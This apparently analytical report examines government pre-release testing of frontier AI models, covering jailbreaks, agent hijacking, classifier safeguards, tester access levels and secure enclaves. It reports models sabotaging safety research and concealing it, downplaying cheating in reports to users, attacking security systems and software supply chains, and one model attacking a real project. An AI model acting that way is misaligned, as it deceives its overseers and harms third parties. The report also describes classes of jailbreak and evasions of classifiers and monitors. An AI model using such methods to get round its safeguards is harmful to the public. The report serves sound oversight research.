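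CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the weakness within one business day. The fix could be fast partly because programmers can often correct a software flaw with a small code change, and blocking one step is enough to stop an attack that depends on a chain of them. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI attacked the product again after the fix.

Agent hijacking itself has no comparable fix. OpenAI tests its models against known hijacking attacks, including a set aimed at web search and other functions the model can call. GPT-5.1 scored 42.3% on that set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.0%, so about one attack in eleven still worked against it.

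The product had already been released when CAISI attacked it, so the public was using the vulnerable version. This case supports continuing access after release, when the product has its final tools and settings.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

CAISI and UK AISI both tested the Constitutional Classifiers around Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in May and August 2025. Anthropic gave them early versions of the classifiers, models with and without safeguards, internal documents and live classifier scores. Testing continued after release, and in critical phases the teams were in contact every day. Anthropic does not date the individual findings or separate the two institutes' contributions, but it describes five types:

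| What the testers found or built | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions that mislead an AI system | Patched the weaknesses |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Restructured the safeguards |
| Ciphers and substituted characters | Improved the detection of disguised text |
| Universal jailbreaks with disguises tailored to Anthropic's defences | Improved the filters at the blind spots |
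| Automated systems that improve an attack step by step | Still using the results to improve safeguards in September 2025 |

The restructuring is the most interesting response because patching has a limit. If a model can decode 50 text encodings and the classifier recognises none of them, training the classifier on one leaves 49. If testers reported another each week, patching the rest would take almost a year, and an attacker would need only one that still worked. A safeguard that could assess the meaning the model extracts from the text, whatever the encoding, would cover all 50.

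The testers' jailbreak evaded Anthropic's standard detection methods. Anthropic says it changed the architecture to address the whole class of weakness. CyberScoop attributes the change to the jailbreak's severity, which may also have played a part. Anthropic's account does not describe the new design, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the class it covers.

The automated systems may matter more than any single jailbreak. The testers used one such system to turn a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Once a method like this works, attackers can get around a patch with some computing time instead of weeks of expert effort. Five months later, UK AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a powerful method of this general kind.

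The institutes also examined Anthropic's wider reasoning about risk, including what evidence the company required, how it monitored a model after release and how fast it could respond to a new attack. Anthropic says this helped it identify assumptions about attackers that might need more support.

### Nuclear knowledge from the government

In the work on Anthropic's nuclear safeguards, the most valuable information came from the government. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic build a classifier for conversations about such weapons.

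NNSA's partnership with Anthropic probably began in April 2024. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year, then used what they had learned to compile a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it, and Anthropic's staff turned it into a classifier.

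NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so, according to Anthropic, they tested the classifier on artificial data. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of test prompts, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

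In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, which were about nuclear weapons, and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, dividing the 3.8% overall error rate by the 5.2% miss rate shows that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. Hardly any prompts in real traffic are harmful, so the overall accuracy figure doesn't carry over to real traffic, where false alarms matter much more.

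The lack of false positives on harmless prompts is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of them. Even a much lower false-positive rate can cause trouble when dangerous conversations are rare. If 100 in a million conversations were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand, it would flag about 95 dangerous conversations and 1,000 harmless ones.

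The classifier raised some false alarms after Anthropic deployed it experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers. This is a good sign, but they did not know the classifier was in use, so they were not trying to evade it. Anthropic reports no test in which experts tried to get past the finished version.

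A list of nuclear warning signs could help any developer, whereas a jailbreak report mainly helps the company whose system has the weakness. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar classifiers with NNSA.

### Jailbreaks of 2026 models

UK AISI has continued to break the safeguards of new models in 2026, often within hours. The best-documented findings concern cybersecurity.

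OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked, as The Decoder also reported. OpenAI confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external testing campaigns.

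GPT-5.5, the model behind these safeguards, was good at hacking. It solved 90.5% of UK AISI's expert-level tasks in at least one of five tries, against 71.4% for GPT-5.4, though the margins of error were wide. In one of ten attempts, it also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. UK AISI thought this might mean the model could attack small, poorly protected networks by itself once it had a way in. A jailbreak of GPT-5.5 therefore offered attackers much more than a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in 2024.

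UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before OpenAI published the model's system card on 9 July, and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. The jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and did not appear to make the model worse at public hacking benchmarks. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

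OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. Needing a new jailbreak for each exchange would make the attack slow and expensive, so the company concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks. With the jailbreaks UK AISI found, an attacker would not have needed a new one each time.

After OpenAI strengthened its defences, the best jailbreak from its automated testing no longer succeeded on any task. That result covers only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about. The time UK AISI needed to find new attacks is better evidence about the system as a whole, and that time apparently stayed short.

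Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fared somewhat better. CNAS, citing Anthropic's system card of June 2026, reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. Long tasks give the safeguards more chances to intervene. If a classifier had an independent 5% chance of catching each step, a 50-step task would escape detection only about 8% of the time. The card's summary describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That may be true for most attackers, but it is generous given that UK AISI partly overcame the safeguards within hours.

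UK AISI's jailbreak did not stop the release of Fable 5. A government order took the model off the market on 12 June (The Next Web, 2026), after the separate report from Amazon's researchers.

Biological safeguards may be harder to break than most others. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. The speaker attributes the difference to the companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of subjects. These figures are not directly comparable with the six hours for GPT-5.5, because the models, testers and access may all have differed.

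Cybersecurity is also hard to police. A company looking for flaws in its own software may send the same request as a criminal, and OpenAI deliberately allows much of the work that could serve either purpose. Its classifiers therefore have to make finer distinctions than if OpenAI blocked the whole subject. That may help explain why OpenAI's monitor caught fewer of the difficult examples in cybersecurity than in biology.

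Government results on jailbreaks of the September 2026 models are harder to find. OpenAI's discussion of jailbreak testing for GPT-6 Astra covers testing by OpenAI itself, four private red-teaming organisations and the biosecurity group SecureBio, but includes no results from a government institute. Anthropic says it has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, though this does not rule out serious jailbreaks at lower levels of its severity scale.

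Anthropic had also changed what counts as a failure. Fable 5.1 allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's classifiers partly blocked, so some answers that would have been safeguard failures in June were permitted in September. Comparing the number of jailbreaks found in the two models would be misleading unless testers applied the same policy to both.

### Misbehaviour without a jailbreak

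UK AISI also tests whether models misbehave on their own initiative and whether monitoring systems would detect it. In its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, it looked for sabotage, meaning deliberately poor work on AI safety research. It found no confirmed case when the model started a task from the beginning. When UK AISI placed the model in the middle of a task where sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued it about 1% of the time. In 76% of those cases, the model reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it to the user.

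These rates are low, but in 3.2% of the first set of cases and 9% of the second, the model showed that it knew it was in a test. It might behave differently outside tests, so UK AISI treated the results only as initial evidence against a strong tendency to sabotage.

UK AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine learning tasks with impossibly high targets to see what it would do when it had a reason to cheat. In its reasoning, the model often described its strategy as cheating, but it then played this down or left it out when it reported to the user. In a separate test of hidden, unwanted actions, monitors that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable than monitors that could also read its reasoning, which worked best with the raw text rather than a summary. A developer that wants to catch such behaviour should therefore give its monitors the full chain of thought.

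Outside tests can also complicate a developer's own conclusions. In September 2026, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, based partly on a simulated hacking exercise run without the usual cyber safeguards. The exercise tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

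On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Claude Mythos 5 had attempted one outside a simulation during a UK AISI test in July. Both results on Astra may be correct, because a model can misbehave in some situations but not others. But OpenAI's test alone would have given too favourable a view of the model.

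### Whether deep access made the difference

All four collaborations of 2024 and 2025 led to new or improved safeguards, which is good evidence that joint testing is worthwhile. The evidence that deep access was responsible is weaker. Anthropic says deeper access lets testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities, and UK AISI says it benefited from the access it received. Both have relevant experience, but neither has published a comparison between testers with deep access and equally skilled testers without it.

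Comparing the 2025 work with earlier tests does not settle the question. In 2024 UK AISI routinely got past the safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with much less help from the developer. By 2025 the safeguards were stronger, and the testers had more experience and could work for months. Any of these changes could have affected what they found.

CAISI's success with ChatGPT Agent is the clearest evidence that access alone does not explain what joint testing has achieved. OpenAI mentions early access to the product, but not a helpful-only model, source code or live readings. The decisive step was to combine two kinds of expertise and return to flaws that had looked useless. In the nuclear work, too, NNSA mainly contributed its staff's existing knowledge of weapons.

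GPT-5.6 allows a rough comparison between testers with similar access. From 3 June, four private organisations could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see classifier labels in real time, as UK AISI could. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch, while UK AISI expected to keep finding jailbreaks. UK AISI's testers may have been more skilled, but OpenAI does not give the number of findings or the hours worked for either group, and it mentions the exact wording of its policies only among the things it gave UK AISI.

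The best argument for deep access is that it gives testers clearly useful information. UK AISI's monitoring tests support this indirectly, since monitors with access to the model's reasoning caught more than monitors without it. A human tester who sees only that a request was blocked is in a similar position to the monitors without access. But these tests don't show how much time the information saves human testers, or whether they would eventually have found the same weaknesses without it. The published cases may also give too favourable a picture, because a company has little reason to write about months of privileged testing that found nothing.

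A fairly small experiment could measure how much time deep access saves testers. Two teams of similar skill would each attack two safeguard systems. The first team would have deep access to system A and ordinary access to system B, and the second team would have the reverse. If the teams took 6 and 10 hours to find a universal jailbreak with deep access, and 30 and 50 hours without it, that would suggest deep access makes the work five times faster, although the developer would have to repeat the experiment with more teams to rule out luck. OpenAI and Anthropic already have the necessary versions of their safeguards, so the main difficulty would be finding enough skilled testers.

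## How deep and how long the access is

Nobody has measured how much time deep access saves, so proposals for how much access testers should get rest largely on judgement. Charnock and colleagues make the most detailed proposal, which separates access into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Government testers have sometimes had good access and information but little time. In 2025 Anthropic gave UK AISI live classifier scores and internal documents for its work on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

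### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When the authors think it may suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and classifiers that testers can switch off | System prompt, topics covered in training, statements about internal test results, design and performance of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
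| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks each word, classifier responses | Tool configurations, settings used in the product, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the testers choose, direct access to the classifiers | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, data used for safety training | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, releases that depend on the test results, or cases where technical tools can protect the developer's secrets |

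A jailbreak is a jailbreak at any level. The levels matter more when testers find nothing. Take the claim that a model cannot guide a novice through making a toxin:

- With AL1, testers could report that they questioned a helpful-only version in many ways and got no useful guidance. The paper calls this basic assurance, because testers cannot try everything a user might type, and a better question might have worked.
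- With AL2, they could add that the model still failed after they had trained it further on similar tasks. Hidden ability would then be less likely.
- With AL3, they could also look for signs in the activations that the model was holding back, and check their conclusion against the developer's full test records.

The case for AL3 rests on research with open models. According to the paper, no outside evaluator has yet tried white-box testing on a closed model. The authors think developers could offer AL2 today, because nondisclosure agreements and access through an API would control most of the risk. Companies have given outsiders access to fine-tuning and log-probabilities before, but no government is publicly known to have had either.

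Time is the weakest part of the scheme. The paper describes AL1 as leaving too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, but its table gives AL1 at least 20 business days, the same as AL2. On a literal reading, a one-week test falls below AL1 however deep the access. The paper also acknowledges that developers can offer different levels on different dimensions, so a developer that reports its level on each of the three dimensions tells the public more than one that claims "AL2".

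Deeper access can sometimes make up for less time. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 60% of the time, a tester who asks 100 times gets an estimate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With log-probabilities, the tester can read off the 60% from a single query. This works less well for models that reason first, because their answer probabilities depend on the reasoning. But extra documents are worth less in a short test, because testers have less time to use them.

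Testers need deeper access to find some weaknesses, however long the test lasts. For example, a backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Testers with black-box access could question the model for months without typing the trigger.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the chapter of the EU's voluntary Code that covers the most advanced models. Developers who sign it commit to giving internal and external evaluation teams "adequate" access, information, time and other resources, including computing power and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score.

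Under the Code, testers should get activations, gradients and helpful-only versions of the model "as appropriate", and the developer has to consider the security risk of providing them. Testers should also get the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results as far as the risk being tested and the test method require. The Code has no fixed list of what counts as adequate access.

The Code is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. That period has to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging and running them, and analysing the results. Charnock and colleagues at one point call the 20 days a requirement, which is a little too strong because a developer could argue that a familiar test on a familiar kind of model needs less time. Twenty business days is four weeks, so the European example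 of a minimum is about as long as the 30-day maximum in Executive Order 14409.

Charnock and colleagues match their levels to three standards that the Code uses to explain "appropriate". AL1 corresponds to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to more innovative methods. This is their own interpretation, and they expect it to change as companies change what they provide. They warn that following best practice does not guarantee compliance. They interpret AL1 as the least a signatory should offer. UK AISI's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, later in the year the Code appeared, lasted a few days and fell well short of AL1.

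Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can go without if it searches early (the Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days) and still finds nobody qualified. It can also skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that add no material risk. A flagship model that is clearly better at hacking or biology would not qualify, so this second exception mostly helps with smaller or cheaper models.

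Access continues after release, when signatories are to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply.

Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory to the Code must send the AI Office a report describing the access and resources it gave outside evaluators, or have the evaluators send those details themselves. European officials may therefore know how long a test lasted even when the public does not.

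### Which standards cover government testers

The Code places duties on developers and requires evaluators to meet standards for expertise, security and confidentiality, which UK AISI or CAISI could presumably meet. But developers choose their evaluators, so neither institute gains a right to test anything. The Code may still help them indirectly. When the Commission published it, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the safety chapter might shape expectations for advanced AI around the world. An institute that asks for four weeks can now point out that many developers have accepted this in Europe.

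AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess the characteristic they are testing. They should also get the system prompt, information about training, internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant. The forum recommends fine-tuning access for any model that users can fine-tune. This is sensible, because testers who can do less than the public will miss things the public can find. Government testers could ask for the same conditions, but AEF-1 does not oblige a developer to agree.

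The Frontier Model Forum sets no minimum for access. Its August 2025 report describes its members' practices, under which developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. According to the report, an assessor who wants to repeat a developer's test needs a nearly identical model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. An assessor who only reviews a test's design can work from documents, and is most useful early, while the developer can still change the design. The report suggests targeted checks for models far from a danger threshold, and adding independent methods for models close to one.

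The report appears to cover government testing, since it mentions classified subjects as a case where outside help is particularly valuable. It excludes assessments of regulatory compliance, such as those the AI Office can carry out. Its main weakness is that the developer decides how closely outsiders examine the developer's own model.

Governments have written surprisingly little about access. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU, completed its *Best Practice* in July 2026. *Best Practice* offers guidance to third-party evaluators who run automated tests. It does not cover red-teaming, and it sets no terms for how much access evaluators should get or for how long. The closest it comes is asking evaluators to record whether a model's safeguards were on or off, and why.

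Two other proposals cover only private testers. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, matches types of access with their risks for evaluation companies and independent researchers. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "assurance levels" for private auditors. Unlike AL1 to AL3, these levels measure how far an auditor has to trust what the company says. According to the paper, the best current practice is at the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

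CAISI and UK AISI therefore have to negotiate their own terms.

### Access to recent models

The table shows what is known about government access to selected models. "Unclear" does not mean the developer has refused to disclose the detail.

| Model | Government testers | Version | Length of access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Unreleased snapshots | Less than a week |
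| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | CAISI and UK AISI | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | UK AISI | Unreleased versions with live safety readings | Several rounds, total unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | UK AISI and, apparently, the US government | Unclear | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Not UK AISI; American testing unclear | Unclear | None for UK AISI |
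| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Reportedly not UK AISI; American testing unclear | Unclear | Reportedly none for UK AISI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | UK AISI; American testing unclear | Cyber safeguards off | Unclear, including whether access began before release |
| Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes UK AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily monitors can detect its misbehaviour. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was vaguer about testing with the US government. He confirmed that the company had been through a "standard testing process together with the government", according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. "Standard" suggests that such testing is routine, but Brockman did not specify in that remark which agency did the work or how long it had.

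UK AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, two weeks after the release. It ran the tests with the cyber safeguards off, so it had more access than an ordinary customer.

The White House's reported request to let American testers go first is a more likely reason that UK AISI missed Mythos 5.1 than customer restrictions alone. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also limited the earlier Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, yet UK AISI was able to test it.

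### What testers can do in a few weeks

SecureBio, a private biosecurity group, has published a much more precise timetable than any government body in the table. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it got access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio therefore had 15 weekdays of access in all, but only six with the updated versions.

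The first five days were worthwhile. SecureBio found that an early version without the external classifiers rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, presumably suppliers' checks on DNA orders. Earlier OpenAI models had usually refused them in the same test. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw alone would not have put the public at risk. But the fix restored a layer of protection that OpenAI would need if someone got past the classifiers.

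Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, testers can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities with existing tools and public benchmarks. Testers have little time to adapt a test, build software around the model or repeat a run that failed.

Good practice takes up much of the time evaluators have with a model. The International Network recommends that they adjust their prompts and settings on 70–80% of the test questions and keep the other 20–30% for the final score, since they may otherwise tune their method to the questions they report on. Each adjustment requires another run, and evaluators also have to read transcripts to find bugs and misunderstood instructions. A team that skips these steps can produce a score in a day, but that score may badly understate what the model can do.

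Some tests take longer to build than any pre-release access window allows. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way to break in, so the model has to find its own. The institute calls it its hardest such test to date, and both Astra models solved it. UK AISI can now reuse the network to test the next model from any developer.

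Testers can also do much of their other preparation before a model arrives. The network recommends writing and approving the planned experiments in advance, along with a draft of the report. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's French member advises testers with little time or access to start by asking what decision the results will inform and which results would change that decision. They can then run light tests and go deeper only where they see a signal.

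### When testers find nothing

Short tests are much better at exposing weak safeguards than at confirming strong ones. UK AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, so a week of access would have been enough. If testers find no jailbreak in a week, the safeguards may be strong, or the testers may have needed more time.

If a tester is equally likely to find a universal jailbreak in every hour of work, and finding one takes T hours on average, the chance of finding none in t hours is e^(−t/T). The table shows this chance for one tester when T is 100 hours.

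| Length of test | Hours of work | Chance of finding no jailbreak | Averages that a failed search rules out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 40 | 67% | Below about 13 hours |
| 20 business days | 160 | 20% | Below about 53 hours |

After a week of unsuccessful testing, the developer can say with some confidence that one tester would need more than 13 hours on average to succeed. That offers little reassurance about a determined attacker with months to spare. Even four weeks of testing supports only a modest claim, which is one reason developers keep searching after release.

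Extra staff can replace some of the time, since four people can put in as many hours in one week (160) as one person can in four. But four people may not build a new test four times as fast, and they still have to wait for the developer to fix what they find. Two weeks of access may be more useful to a large team than four weeks to a tiny one, so the length of a test means little without the number of testers.

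### The cost of longer tests

Longer tests take more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed 75 days later. A four-week test would take more than a third of that interval.

Four weeks of outside testing would not necessarily delay the release by four weeks, because the developer can run its own tests and finish the safeguards in the meantime. Testing the finished product is harder to schedule. If the safeguards are ready ten days before the planned launch, either outside testers get only ten days with them or the developer postpones the launch.

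The model may also change during a long test, which can leave testers with results for a version that nobody will use. Freezing it for 20 business days would prevent this, but would do more harm by delaying repairs, which are much of the reason for testing before release. OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra during SecureBio's test partly because SecureBio had found something wrong with it.

Splitting the time is a better answer. Testers could spend the first two or three weeks measuring capabilities on a helpful-only version, since late changes to refusals and classifiers hardly affect those results. They could attack the safeguards as the developer finishes them, and use the last few days to repeat the most important attacks on the launch candidate. Testing can then total 20 business days even if the final product exists for only a week of them. The developer has to provide the helpful-only version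 early and, at the end, change the launch candidate only to fix serious problems.

### Continuous work

Anthropic and OpenAI both prefer continuous work with the institutes to a single test before each launch. In its 2025 account of the collaboration, Anthropic argued that outside teams who keep working on a system come to know it well and find more complex vulnerabilities than they would in a single evaluation. OpenAI also did not tie UK AISI's work on biological safeguards to a single launch.

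The strongest reason to give testers access for months is that it leaves time for repairs. In a two-week test just before a launch, testers might report a jailbreak in the first week and check one fix in the second. In its months of work with OpenAI, UK AISI could attack each fix and then attack the revised version. Testers also don't have to relearn the system before each test, and a finding that comes too late for one launch can still improve the next.

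*Frontier AI Auditing* adds that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it. The paper recommends stating the conditions under which each finding holds and withdrawing the finding when they no longer do. For example, a finding that a classifier stops a particular jailbreak would lapse when the developer retrained the classifier. The paper also recommends occasional deep assessments, extra reviews after a release or a serious incident, and automated checks in between. These recommendations are meant for private auditors, but government testers face the same problem.

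Continuous work also has drawbacks. A single test of a named version on known dates is easier to compare with tests of other companies' models. Months of tests on changing prototypes are harder to summarise, and a report of year-long collaboration could hide that testers had little time with the version the company released. Continuous work also takes up more staff time, and CAISI is small and has agreements with five developers, so it probably cannot follow all five closely at once. It might do better to reserve continuous work for the safeguards on the most capable models and test the rest when they change substantially.

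A long relationship does not guarantee access to the next model either. UK AISI had been testing Anthropic's models before release for more than two years, but it did not get early access to Mythos 5.1. According to Ticong, the Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that the institute was still collaborating closely with the company, but neither side disclosed whether British testers would receive the model later.

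## Preventing leaks and accidents during testing

The longer testers have access and the more documents they receive, the more secrets they have to protect. Most of the precautions are ordinary computer security measures to stop people from stealing or misusing what a developer shares. Testers also have to guard against the model itself. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used its internet connection to attack a real software project.

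### What could escape

| What could escape | Who could misuse it | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A hostile state or criminal group that wants its own copy | Weights stay on the developer's servers |
| Help from an unprotected model | A dishonest tester, or someone with a tester's stolen password | Vetted staff, expiring accounts, logs |
| Working jailbreaks | Anyone with an account on the public product | Few readers, no publication before a fix |
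| Safeguard designs | Attackers looking for a weak spot | Least-privilege access, on-site reading |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Competing developers | Nondisclosure agreements, separate teams |

A developer can close a stolen account within minutes and retrain a classifier to stop a leaked jailbreak, but it can't get its weights back once someone has copied them. Whoever has the copy can run the model with no classifier, no monitoring and no account to ban.

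Charnock and colleagues think outside testers are unlikely to leak a company's secrets, but they describe several ways it could happen. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack. An honest tester who has studied one company's classifiers may later give a rival a useful hint without realizing it. CAISI is probably too small to avoid this by assigning a separate team to each developer.

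### Protections during a test

Testers normally work through an API, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Someone who steals a tester's laptop may find saved conversations on it, but not the model.

CAISI's classified testing complicates this arrangement, because classified networks normally have no connection to a company's commercial servers. The developer has to either copy the weights to a government machine or run servers that the government has approved for classified material. It is unclear which approach CAISI and the developers use.

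Before testers get access, the government and the developer agree on who may take part and on what terms. The testers undergo background checks and are bound by a nondisclosure agreement and by rules of engagement that define what they may attack. The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to show that they can protect privileged access before they receive it. It considers security guarantees particularly important when the model has fewer protections than the public version.

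Temporary accounts expire when the test ends. Least-privilege access gives each tester only what the job requires. A virologist attacking the biology classifier needs the helpful-only model and the biology policy, but not the list of open cybersecurity vulnerabilities, so someone who stole the virologist's password wouldn't get that list either. Developers can also separate duties, for instance by having one person request that the classifiers be turned off and another approve it.

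Logs record who connected, which files they opened and what they did. They discourage misuse and help investigators afterwards, but they prevent damage only if somebody reads them in time. They are also sensitive, because the log of a successful attack contains both the jailbreak and the harmful answer.

Testers can read the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues mention reading rooms, escorts and a ban on wireless connections for outsiders' devices. UK AISI announced a San Francisco office in May 2024, which should make visits to OpenAI and Anthropic easier. But on-site reading is slow, and testers who have to leave an architecture diagram in a locked room must rely on memory when they attack the model.

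Charnock and colleagues take many of these measures from other industries, so developers could require them of government testers but do not necessarily do so. The measures also take up the developer's staff time. The Frontier Model Forum's general rule is to give assessors only the information they need. That works well for weights, which testers rarely need to hold, but it is harder to apply to documents, because nobody knows before a test which details will help testers find a weakness.

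### The terms in Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 makes officials' early access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual-property protection, use and nondisclosure. The Federal Register text defines none of these terms. Presumably, cybersecurity means securing the computers that can reach the model, and insider risk means guarding against officials who might abuse their access.

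The requirement on use may matter most to developers. The NSA assesses models but also gathers foreign intelligence, and a model that excels at finding software flaws would be valuable for intelligence work. A developer might therefore want a promise that officials will use the model only for testing.

The order requires only "appropriate" terms. It also creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate agreement or another law.

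### Handling the weaknesses that testers find

Software security handles new flaws through a routine called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker fixes the flaw, and the finder then publishes it. Many finders set a deadline so the maker can't delay the fix indefinitely. In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published work on how far such approaches suit AI safeguards.

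The rules for disclosing software flaws don't fit jailbreaks perfectly, because a fix for a jailbreak is often less complete than a fix for a software flaw. The same jailbreak may also work on other companies' models. If testers publish it the day after one developer fixes it, they expose every other developer whose model has the same weakness. Testers should warn those developers first, but their nondisclosure agreements may forbid it, so these agreements need an exception for shared weaknesses.

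Testers and developers can safely publish some information early, such as the type of weakness and its severity, if they withhold the working attack. Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly this in their 2025 accounts of government testing.

Hacking tests can also turn up real flaws in other people's software. These flaws need the same discretion. Executive Order 14409 provides for a clearinghouse to validate software flaws and coordinate patches.

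### Secure enclaves

Access through an API protects the developer's secrets better than the government's, because the testers' questions arrive on the company's servers, and a good set of questions about nuclear weapons may itself be classified. NNSA and Anthropic avoided this problem by testing their nuclear classifier on artificial prompts. A secure enclave could let them use real ones.

An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts what it holds in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. A private test of a private model would work roughly like this:

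1. The developer and the testers agree on a test program, including exactly what it may output.
2. The enclave loads the program and issues a signed fingerprint of it. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on.
3. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the testers send their questions the same way. Each side releases its decryption key only to the enclave with the right fingerprint.
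4. The enclave runs the test and outputs only the agreed result, such as "142 of 200 correct".

When testing runs inside an enclave, the testers never hold the weights and the developer never sees the test questions. If the enclave also fingerprints the model file, the testers can confirm that a later test uses the same version.

This method works better for fixed tests than for red-teaming. Red-teamers can't tell from a score of 142 what caused the 58 failures, and they have to read each answer before choosing their next attempt. The enclave could show the answers only to them, but then the developer couldn't see what they were doing with an unprotected model and would have to trust the government to supervise them.

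Enclaves also have practical limits. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties must still be online at the same time. They expect that such tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. Both sides must also trust the hardware manufacturer.

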